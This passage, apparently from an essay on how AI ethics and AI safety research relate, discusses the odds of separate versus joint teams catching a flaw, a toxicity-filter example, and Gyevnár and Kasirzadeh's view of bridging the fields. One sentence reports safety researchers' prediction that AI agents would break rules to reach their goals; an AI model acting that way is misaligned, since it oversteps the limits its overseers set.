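A joint team with a 25% chance of missing the flaw would be more likely to catch it than either team alone, but less likely than the two teams working separately. Without first agreeing on an agenda, ethics researchers warned about prejudice in language models, and safety researchers predicted that AI agents would break rules to reach their goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging the fields can dilute useful criticism and that open confrontation is sometimes more productive.

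But the calculation assumes that each team is looking for the flaw. In the toxicity filter example, one team counts toxic posts and the other compares error rates, so neither would notice that a small change to the filter could satisfy both.
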